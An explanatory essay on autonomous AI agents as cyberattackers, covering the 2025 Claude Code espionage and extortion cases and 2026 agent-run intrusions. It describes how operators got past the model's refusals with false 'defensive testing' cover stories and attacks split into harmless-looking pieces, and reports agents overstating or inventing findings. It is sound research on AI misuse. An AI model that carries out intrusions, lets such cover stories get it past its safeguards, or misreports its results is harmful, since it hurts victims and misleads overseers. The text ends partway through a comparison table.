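# Autonomous AI agents as attackers, and what they change in arguments about AI misuse

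## What does an uplift argument assume about the attacker?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), misuse means harm that a person causes by deliberately directing an AI system toward it. Examples include a fraudster having a chatbot write convincing emails and an intruder having it look for flaws in a bank's software. Most arguments about the size of this danger assume a person who already wants to do harm, and depend on how much further that person can get with AI than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift.

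The uplift argument suited systems that answered questions and wrote text or code on request. It fits less well with events since 2025, including an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the hands-on work and, in 2026, attacks on real systems that no person had ordered. How much of the argument still holds depends on what it assumes about the attacker.

### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

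For a given actor attempting a given harm, the definition is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with existing tools)

P stands for probability, and "existing tools" covers whatever the actor would otherwise use, such as search engines, textbooks, ready-made hacking software or hired help. If the actor could learn something equally well from a model or a web search, the two probabilities are the same and the uplift is zero, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

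In an example with invented numbers, a moderately skilled criminal tries to steal customer records from mid-sized companies. With ordinary tools, 4 attempts in 100 succeed, and with an AI system, 10 in 100 do. The uplift is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, or six percentage points, so a criminal who makes 50 attempts a year can expect five successes instead of two. The same system might raise an expert team's success rate from 0.60 to 0.62. The team's uplift is only 0.02, but it is still by far the more dangerous attacker. Uplift measures only what AI adds to an attacker's chance of success, so a low figure does not mean that the attacker poses little danger.

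AI can also help an attacker in ways that this subtraction leaves out. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call the rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and add "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger and better-defended victims). Using input from cybersecurity experts and from language models playing experts, they estimated that AI raised the total risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, with no single factor dominating. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

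Organisations do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. The AI developer Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but does not define a method. Its competitor OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means changes in performance from one model version to the next, a usage that involves no human. The paper proposes that a claim of uplift should specify the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect on a human outcome, the alternative used for comparison and the period of study. Many public statements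 that a model "provides uplift" would not meet this standard.

To measure uplift, researchers usually run a trial in which one group has the AI system and a control group has only basic internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes this design and its weak points. Search engines now build AI into their results, and participants in the control group can use a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Either one narrows the measured gap between the groups. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure a single success rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 laboratory study, argues for well-defined measurements at several key points along a procedure, because a pass-or-fail result at the end doesn't show where the AI helped.

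### Marginal risk and the history of the idea

The uplift argument took shape before large language models were widely used. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to take over tasks that ordinarily need human labour, intelligence and expertise. More actors could then carry out a given attack and do so more often, and more targets would be worth attacking. Their leading example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one person's life and contacts and writes a message to fit. This works better than mass phishing but takes more labour, because someone has to research each target. Automation would remove much of that labour.

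Six years later the dispute had moved to open foundation models, large general-purpose models whose weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) anyone can download. Critics feared that such models would give dangerous knowledge to people who would misuse it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, meaning how much these models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information.

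Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also includes the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing it has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including the malicious actors and their resources; describes the existing risk; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of added risk; asks how easily defences could adapt; and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

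*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* tests its framework on software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers already had such tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. The paper, published in February 2024, reports no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models, and it judges the marginal risk to be low. It states that this judgement depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on improving models not dramatically changing the balance between offence and defence. Those conditions will not hold indefinitely, which is a reason to consider the method separately from the 2024 verdict. The framework also has a more basic limit. It starts with a malicious actor, so it cannot assess an attack without one, and a footnote sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative.

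### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's computers takes several kinds of work. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning what systems the target runs and who works there. They then get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a public website. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so they move through the internal network, collecting more passwords and permissions on the way. In an espionage or extortion case, the last stage is theft, in which they find the valuable data and copy it out. Security teams often use a finer division from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 categories of objective. Real attacks skip some of these categories, repeat others and vary the order.

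In the models of Murray and colleagues an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. The invented criminal's 4 and 10 per cent could come about like this:

| Stage (all figures invented) | Existing tools | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Entry | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Movement inside the network | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Theft of data | 0.40 | 0.50 |
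| Whole attack | 0.04 | 0.10 |

No single stage becomes even twice as likely to succeed, but the whole attack becomes two and a half times as likely to. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication is a simplification. It ignores partial success and the fact that a trick that has worked once inside a network tends to work again. It also leaves out who connects the stages, which involves reading the reconnaissance results, deciding which way in to try, and noticing when an attempt has failed and why. A person did all of this when AI only answered questions.

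### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into four parts: perception of its surroundings, reasoning and planning, memory, and action through tools. An attacking agent's tools might be a command line, a network scanner and a program for sending web requests. On each pass, the model examines the current state, chooses a next step and calls a tool. The tool's output, including any error message, becomes part of the model's input for the next pass. The loop ends when the agent reaches its objective or a step limit.

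The model needs other software to run this loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. Claude Code, the company's programming product, is one example. People use both terms loosely, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with practitioners' confusion over them. For studying attacks, it is useful to define "harness" broadly, as all the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. A harness may also contain approval gates, where the agent stops until a person authorises the next step.

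Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing a model and a harness together. An attacker can get more out of the same model by building a better harness, and a score from one harness may understate what the model does in another.

### What the human attacker contributes

In setting up their scenarios, Murray and colleagues write that "there needs to be a threat actor". Few people working on misuse would have thought this needed defending. It expresses the human-attacker assumption, which is that a person behind every attack supplies the intent, the choice of target, the skilled labour and whatever restraint there is. These four contributions are separable, and each simplified the analysis in a different way.

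An uplift argument assumes that a person or organisation intends the harm, even if the company hosting the model can only guess at that intent from users' requests. The same technical act, such as examining software for flaws, can be maintenance or preparation for a crime, depending on the person's purpose. Relying on human intent let analysts study misuse without any theory of how an AI system behaves when nobody is directing it to do harm. Brundage and colleagues accordingly limited their scope to scenarios in which an individual or organisation acts with an aim to undermine someone's security.

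**Choice of target.** People attack for money, secrets, political advantage or revenge, and they weigh the prize against the effort. An analyst who knows the attackers can therefore infer something about their likely victims. Murray and colleagues grouped potential targets partly by what attackers want from them, and discarded combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyist hackers against critical infrastructure. Even the 2018 forecast that AI would widen the range of victims relied on this trade-off, since less rewarding targets become worth attacking when attacks take less effort.

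Competent intruders are scarce and take years to train. Their scarcity limits how many groups can attempt a difficult operation and how many operations a capable group can run at once. Analysts could rank attackers by skill and resources, as in the five-level scale that Murray and colleagues adopt, which runs from amateurs to the most cyber-capable states. Uplift was designed to measure the contribution of skilled labour. An experimenter can give a novice an AI system and see how much of the missing skill it replaces.

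Some people who could carry out an attack do not, because they fear arrest or because their conscience stops them. A large operation also needs accomplices, any of whom may refuse or go to the police. The formula for uplift leaves out this restraint. For a long time the omission did not matter, because the baselines of Murray and colleagues rest mainly on historical rates of attack, which already reflect the attacks that people decided against. Brundage and colleagues did expect restraint to weaken somewhat, since AI can give attackers more anonymity and more psychological distance from their victims. They argued by analogy with military drone operators, who must still watch their targets and frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This is weak evidence about computer crime, where the attacker rarely sees a victim anyway, but it does identify restraint as something that a change of technology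 can weaken.

### Uplift and autonomy

Evaluators have begun to treat attacks without a human operator as a separate category. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, follows Google in separating two routes to harm in cyberspace. On the "uplift" route, AI makes human attackers more effective and lowers the technical barrier by working with them. On the "autonomy" route, AI is the primary operator and carries out the attack from first reconnaissance to final objective.

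The two routes need different tests. For uplift, Liu and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver must find a hidden string of text. Each puzzle isolates a skill that an attacker might lack. For autonomy, they use 32 simulated environments that are more like a real network in their disorder. Some mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, so the agent must work out where to attack. Others place the target behind a working firewall or behind another machine that the agent must capture first.

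The uplift and autonomy routes partly overlap. In the uplift test, agents attempt the puzzles alone, and their success rate is a proxy for the help a human attacker would get. The test estimates neither of the two probabilities in the formula, because it doesn't measure the same actor with and without AI. The autonomy route still involves a human. Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of automation as a simpler workflow for "the malicious user", who has the harmful purpose and hands over the work.

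An attack of that kind is a delegated attack, in which a person sets the harmful goal and agents carry out most or all of the steps. The agents do the skilled work and may make some decisions about targets, but the intent is still a person's. An undirected attack, in which an agent attacks a system that no person told it to attack, fits neither of the two routes. The closest concept in the older literature is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and, under strict definitions, there is no clear way to regain it. Researchers have mostly studied loss of control separately from misuse. Murray and colleagues name the two as different risks before modelling only misuse, Brundage and colleagues left unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety, and many taxonomies of AI risk make a similar distinction.

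## How much of the 2025 espionage campaign did the AI carry out?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a delegated attack on a scale that nobody had documented before. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, detected the operation in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

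That estimate covers only tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude needed an operator's approval for the most serious steps. An AI can therefore do most of the work in an attack while making few of the decisions.

### The six phases

The operators built a harness that connected Claude Code to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Several instances of Claude ran at once, some as orchestrators that divided an attack into small technical jobs and others as sub-agents that each did one job, such as scanning for flaws or checking whether a stolen password worked. Anthropic's description is unclear about how much of the coordination came from the model. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude itself as the orchestration system. In another, it says that "orchestration logic" in the surrounding software kept the running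 record of the attack and moved it from phase to phase, with Claude as the "execution engine".

In the first phase, people did nearly everything. They picked the targets, entered them into the harness and persuaded Claude to take part. Claude then carried out the second phase, reconnaissance, with hardly any guidance. It worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It operated a web browser, catalogued hundreds of services and examined how the targets' systems checked users' identities. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude sent its findings to a person and waited for that person to review them before continuing.

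In the third phase, Claude searched for a way in. In Anthropic's example, it found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Claude researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote the attack code and confirmed that it worked by getting a response from the target. It then wrote up the results for an operator, who read them and approved the break-in.

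In the fourth phase, again with the operators' authorisation, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates, tried them on other machines and worked out which systems each one gave access to. The operators reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic saw Claude act most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. Against one technology company, Claude queried databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by its intelligence value. The operators intervened only to approve the final selection of data to take.

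Anthropic counts documentation as the sixth phase of the campaign, although Claude kept written records throughout. Operators could use the records to resume an interrupted attack or pass it to a colleague. Some evidence suggests the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent

Anthropic has given several descriptions of what its percentage measures. The full report refers to tactical operations and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". A shorter post under the same title applies the figure to the campaign as a whole. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave two more descriptions at a congressional hearing in December 2025, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He spoke of work that had previously required humans, but in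 writing he referred to the campaign's tasks. These measures could give quite different numbers. An unweighted count of tasks, for example, would treat a brief scan and an afternoon of writing attack code as equal.

The full report also gives times for two episodes, from which one can work out the human share of the hours:

| Episode | Claude | Operators | Human share, pairing short with short and long with long | Human share, widest possible range |
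|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2–4.0% | 0.8–14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0–5.3% | 1.4–14.3% |

In the short version of the first episode, people worked for 2 of the 62 minutes, or 3.2 per cent. Pairing the least human time with the most agent time, and the reverse, gives the widest range. The more natural method pairs the short times with each other and the long times with each other. It puts the human share at 3 to 5 per cent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 per cent of effort that Anthropic gives for the campaign. Both figures can be right, because the episodes come from the middle of an intrusion and leave out the choice of target and the preparation.

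Some human work may be missing from both figures. Anthropic can see only what happened on Claude, so its logs would not include any hours an operator spent checking stolen passwords with other software. A larger omission is the work of building the harness, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system. Whether to include that work depends on the purpose of the count. It was a large part of the effort behind the first intrusion, but the group could use the same harness against all 30 targets and again later.

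Anthropic cites the campaign's speed as proof of autonomy. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could have typed instructions. (The shorter post at first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.) But a simple script can also outpace a typist, so speed alone does not show that the model chose the next step. Stronger evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing the stolen material itself rather than explaining it to a human reader.

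### Execution share and decision share

An agent's execution share is the part of an operation's work that it does, and its decision share is the part of the consequential choices that it makes. Claude's execution share in the GTG-1002 campaign was high, even if we discount Anthropic's figure heavily. Its decision share was much lower. People chose the targets and had to approve exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and the final removal of data. The shorter post reports "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. If those were the only consequential choices and people made all of them, Claude's decision share was zero.

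Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That description fits this division better than Anthropic's phrase, "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

Human approval came rather late, however. In the first timed episode, Claude had already tried its attack code on the victim's server before anyone approved "exploitation". In the database episode, it logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results, all before an operator approved the "final exfiltration targets". An operator who refused at that point could still have limited the theft, but the intrusion had already happened.

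Operators also relied on Claude's summaries. Someone who reviews several hours of work in five minutes can reject a recommendation but will rarely learn which options the agent dropped. Claude decided which services to probe, which flaw to pursue and which records looked valuable. These choices were individually minor, but together they determined what reached the operator. Any estimate of how decisions were split between Claude and the operators therefore depends on a judgement about which choices matter.

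An extortion case from earlier in 2025 shows the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) calls it "vibe hacking". A cybercriminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data from potentially 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from this case. In the earlier operation, it said, humans had remained "very much in the loop", directing the work.

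In the August account, by contrast, Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview from the time in which Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The accounts are compatible if the criminal gave instructions continually but left many substantive decisions to Claude. In that case, the extortionist's agent did a smaller share of the execution than GTG-1002's but perhaps made a larger share of the decisions. Anthropic's comparison is based on how often a human intervened, which is a poor guide to who made which decisions.

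### Unreliable results and ordinary tools

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though its judgement concerns the models of 2025. The errors also give attackers a reason to keep requiring human approval, since an agent that acts on a false finding wastes time and may alert the victim.

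The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security professionals also use, such as network scanners, password crackers and tools for attacking databases. The code it wrote itself connected these programs to Claude. Anthropic concludes that attacks of this kind could spread quickly, even to groups with less experience and money. Klein's remark about the harness is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, because the harness was the only component the group could not download, and building it took skilled people.

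Most of the attempted intrusions failed. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, and says this could reflect good defences or the limits of the AI-driven approach. There is no public figure for the group's success rate without Claude, so outsiders cannot calculate the uplift. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack showed models "uplifting dedicated, sophisticated groups". His evidence was a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. This is evidence that Claude saved labour, and so provided what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, but it does not show that any single attempt became more likely to succeed.

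### What the operators told Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got round the training in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing, in which an organisation agrees to a simulated attack to find its weaknesses. They also split each attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Graham testified that they spread the pieces over many accounts, each running separate instances of the model. GTG-2002 had used a similar cover story, writing into Claude Code's standing instructions that the work was security testing under official support contracts.

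A human team is harder to deceive for long, because ten hired intruders who compare notes will probably realise what they are doing. Claude's instances did the work of accomplices without knowing they were part of an attack, and someone planning a crime has less to fear from helpers who do not know about it. The restraint that Anthropic had trained into the model failed because it depended on the model recognising an attack.

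It is unclear how fully the model was deceived. Sorting stolen files by intelligence value is an odd task for a defensive test, and the report doesn't include the prompts that would show what each instance of the model could see. Anthropic, not the model, stopped the campaign. The company's automated monitoring flagged suspicious activity within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive action, and human investigators followed up. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

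### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security firms that report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file signatures the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist known as djnn objects that little of the report can be verified. The same article notes that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity did publish indicators for a group it believed was using language models.

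Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. This partly answers the complaint about defence, but it does not help anyone outside those groups check the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent, which in any case is based on Claude's usage logs and not on traces in the victims' networks. MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack methods, has an entry on the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but it cites Anthropic's account almost throughout and so does not provide independent confirmation.

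Other critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Meta had released open models, so LeCun was not neutral. Anthropic does have policy aims, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But the report also exposed a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards, and Graham repeated its main claims under oath.

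The attribution to China rests on the same source. Graham cited the network the group used to hide its location, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched China's, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said in response that the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested the group wanted to be seen. Graham said the group used an American model because American technology was the most advanced.

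Some experts also doubted how much Claude had added. Beaumont called the techniques off-the-shelf, and Graham agreed that none was fundamentally new. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. She described the operation as "a hybrid model", with AI working under human direction. In the same article, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, accepted that the attacks were trivial but thought their orchestration was new and that the AI had largely handled it by itself.

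Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to comply when nobody else could. In remarks reproduced in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models give attackers what they want "90% of the time". His figure describes how often the models comply, whereas Anthropic's percentage is the share of the work the AI did, which could be high even if many requests were refused or failed.

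Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done, how often humans had to intervene, or how reliable the outputs were. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what share of the execution the AI carried out.

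## Have later attacks run without a human in the loop?

In the autumn of 2026, agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies with almost no supervision, and Google found a system that could launch attacks without human approval. A person set the goal in each case. These attacks involved less human control than GTG-1002, whose operators had to approve the most serious steps. But the break-ins are much better documented than what the attackers did afterwards.

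### From April to September 2026

In late April, Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet common outside the laboratory. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, quotes her as expecting them "very, very soon". She mostly described attackers using models for advice. Those who used to stop for days or weeks to research their next step were now asking a model in the middle of an operation.

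Two weeks later, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used AI for more than advice. The group used two agent programs, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents mapped the targets' systems, chose which scanning tool to run next and checked whether suspected flaws were real. Google's account covers the search for weaknesses and does not mention a successful break-in.

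In another case from the second quarter of the year, agents took over after the attacker had broken in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that a suspected profit-seeking criminal got into an organisation's cloud systems and built a harness there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors and switching internet addresses without an operator.

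More cases followed in the summer. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story, mentions two that the Israeli firm Gambit Security investigated. In August Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a programming tool, to break into seven organisations. In September it reported that agents had breached 25 companies and taken at least 600,000 credit card records. Google also thinks AI probably helped attackers who broke into hundreds of organisations in August through flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, they probably used AI to build and test the attack code and to compile a list of targets.

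Anthropic published its own survey, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, on 1 September. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, files it under 37 of the labels Anthropic uses to track threat actors, but files the 2025 espionage report under only one. The difference gives some idea of how much misuse the company now follows. It does not show how many of those actors left the work to agents, because a label identifies the actor and not who or what carried out the steps.

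### The campaign against 1,200 websites

The best-documented case of 2026 was discovered because the attackers left their control panels open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, was scanning the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that lets several AI agents work together on a problem. An operator enters a goal, and the platform divides it among the agents. They run commands, post what they find on a shared board and follow each other's leads, so they can work for hours without new instructions. Cairn's author says it was not designed for hacking.

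From about 2 October, Fagerland found roughly two dozen copies in malicious use and could watch the agents at work. One operator stole a large amount of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the goals were blunt, such as "obtain credit card details", an example given in ynet's *עם כמה פקודות בסינית וצבא סוכני AI*.

The most active operator was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By the time Reuters published its story on 19 October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had got into more than 100. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted a foothold in the shops and their payment systems for later use.

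The campaign's pace suggests that it ran with little human supervision. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian account of NorForge's findings, reports that a successful intrusion took just under 23 hours on average. A hundred of them add up to about 2,300 hours, but the campaign had been running for only about 500, so an average of four or five of the eventual successes must have been in progress at any moment, alongside many more failures. One person could hardly have followed all of this, let alone approved each step. None of the accounts mentions a human approval step, and Fagerland, who had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, told Reuters that the technology had advanced beyond needing it.

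It is less clear who chose the victims. According to the Reuters story, the hacker sent the agents to attack shops in four countries, while in the Russian account the agents selected the shops. That account also mentions more than 1,100 separate attack projects, nearly as many as there were sites. This suggests that most projects had a single target from the start, but the target could have come from the hacker, a script working through a list, or an earlier search by agents. Even if agents picked the individual shops, the hacker chose the kind of victim and the countries.

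The agents did make substantial decisions during the attacks. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main web application, so they searched public records for other systems connected to it. They found a control panel, noticed a subtle flaw in how it handled data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had made the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed and said it was "not script kiddie stuff," meaning that it was beyond amateurs who run other people's tools.

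The word "reported" matters in that example because Claude had claimed successes in 2025 that turned out to be false. Much of what outsiders know about this campaign comes from the agents' own records in Cairn. Reuters used those records to identify victims and contacted them. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had hit a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website, and two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been compromised. The remaining victims did not reply. At least some of the break-ins were therefore real, but Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took.

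### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own harness, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download one. Cairn is one of several open-source frameworks that coordinate agents for security work. Most of the others were made for penetration testing, which means simulated attacks that the target has agreed to. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described the problem in a post titled *ARTEX and Friends* on 30 October 2026. Two weeks later the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals, energy companies and others.

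Google has seen attackers use Cairn in intrusions against organisations, including some in the American aerospace sector. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that, from late August to early October, another attacker used a modified version of a framework called PentAGI to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. The users include criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups.

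Attackers with similar targets, working within months of each other, have made very different choices about how much to delegate to AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises what the security company TrendAI found on three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and then left exposed. On one server, a framework called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents and covered every stage from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. It tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses. On another, a person led the attack and used a language model for planning and building tools. The operator of the third server was an experienced intruder who used AI only to write scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations had the same operator.

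Symantec, another security company, caught an agent built to run with even less supervision. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service to attract attackers. In the summer of 2026, someone sent it an agent's full instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these included about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was supposed to scan the internet for victims, break in, steal credentials, install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker, and reinfect any machine whose owner had cleaned it. Symantec has evidence of what the operator wanted the agent to do, but not that it worked, because the honeypot never executed the tools.

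The agent was also designed to run on other people's AI models, by finding services that their owners had left open or by using stolen keys. This saves the attacker money and removes a check by people outside the operation. Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 by banning its accounts, but an attacker who uses a stranger's model has no account of their own to ban, and if the model runs on the stranger's own computers, no AI company is monitoring its use.

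### exploit_agent

In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described exploit_agent, a system it had found on an exposed server. The system uses the fact that a security update reveals the flaw it fixes to anyone who reads the new code closely, while those who haven't installed the update remain vulnerable. Attackers have long exploited this by hand.

exploit_agent automates the process. It monitors popular web applications and compares the code before and after each update. Several language models, some run by outside companies and some on the attacker's own machines, work out which flaw the developer fixed. The system then writes an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that it could launch an attack without seeking approval or waiting for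 further instructions.

These are known flaws, which are easier for a model to handle than a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before any fix exists. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that, for a known flaw, the attacker can point the model at a small body of material, such as the two versions of the code, the release notes and published research. Finding a zero-day requires a much wider search.

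The server also held scripts for use after a break-in and data stolen from victims. The scripts could explore an internal network, guess passwords, install hidden programs for remote control and remove those left by rival attackers. Google inferred from traces of the victims that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. In February, France's national cybersecurity agency had written that it knew of no AI-assisted attacks on French organisations, as Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* points out.

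It is hard to establish what exploit_agent achieved. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the work up to and including exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gives no number of victims and does not explicitly connect the stolen data to any exploit the system wrote. The operator could have taken that data in an ordinary attack and stored it on the same server. A comment in the configuration file calls the system a "pilot", which would fit an early trial. The evidence also does not show whether agents or a person ran the scripts meant for use after a break-in.

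The operator's identity is equally uncertain. The comments in the configuration file are in Russian, and one is an instruction to enter the access keys "here, not in the chat", which sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user. If a chatbot wrote the comments, the Russian may show only what language the operator typed in. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* also cautions against treating the comments as reliable evidence of origin, and Google has not attributed the system to any group or state.

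### The five cases compared

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the targets | Approval gates | What succeeded | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credential theft, April–June 2026 | A suspected profit-seeking criminal | Not public | None reported once the agents started | Theft of thousands of credentials | Mandiant's investigation |
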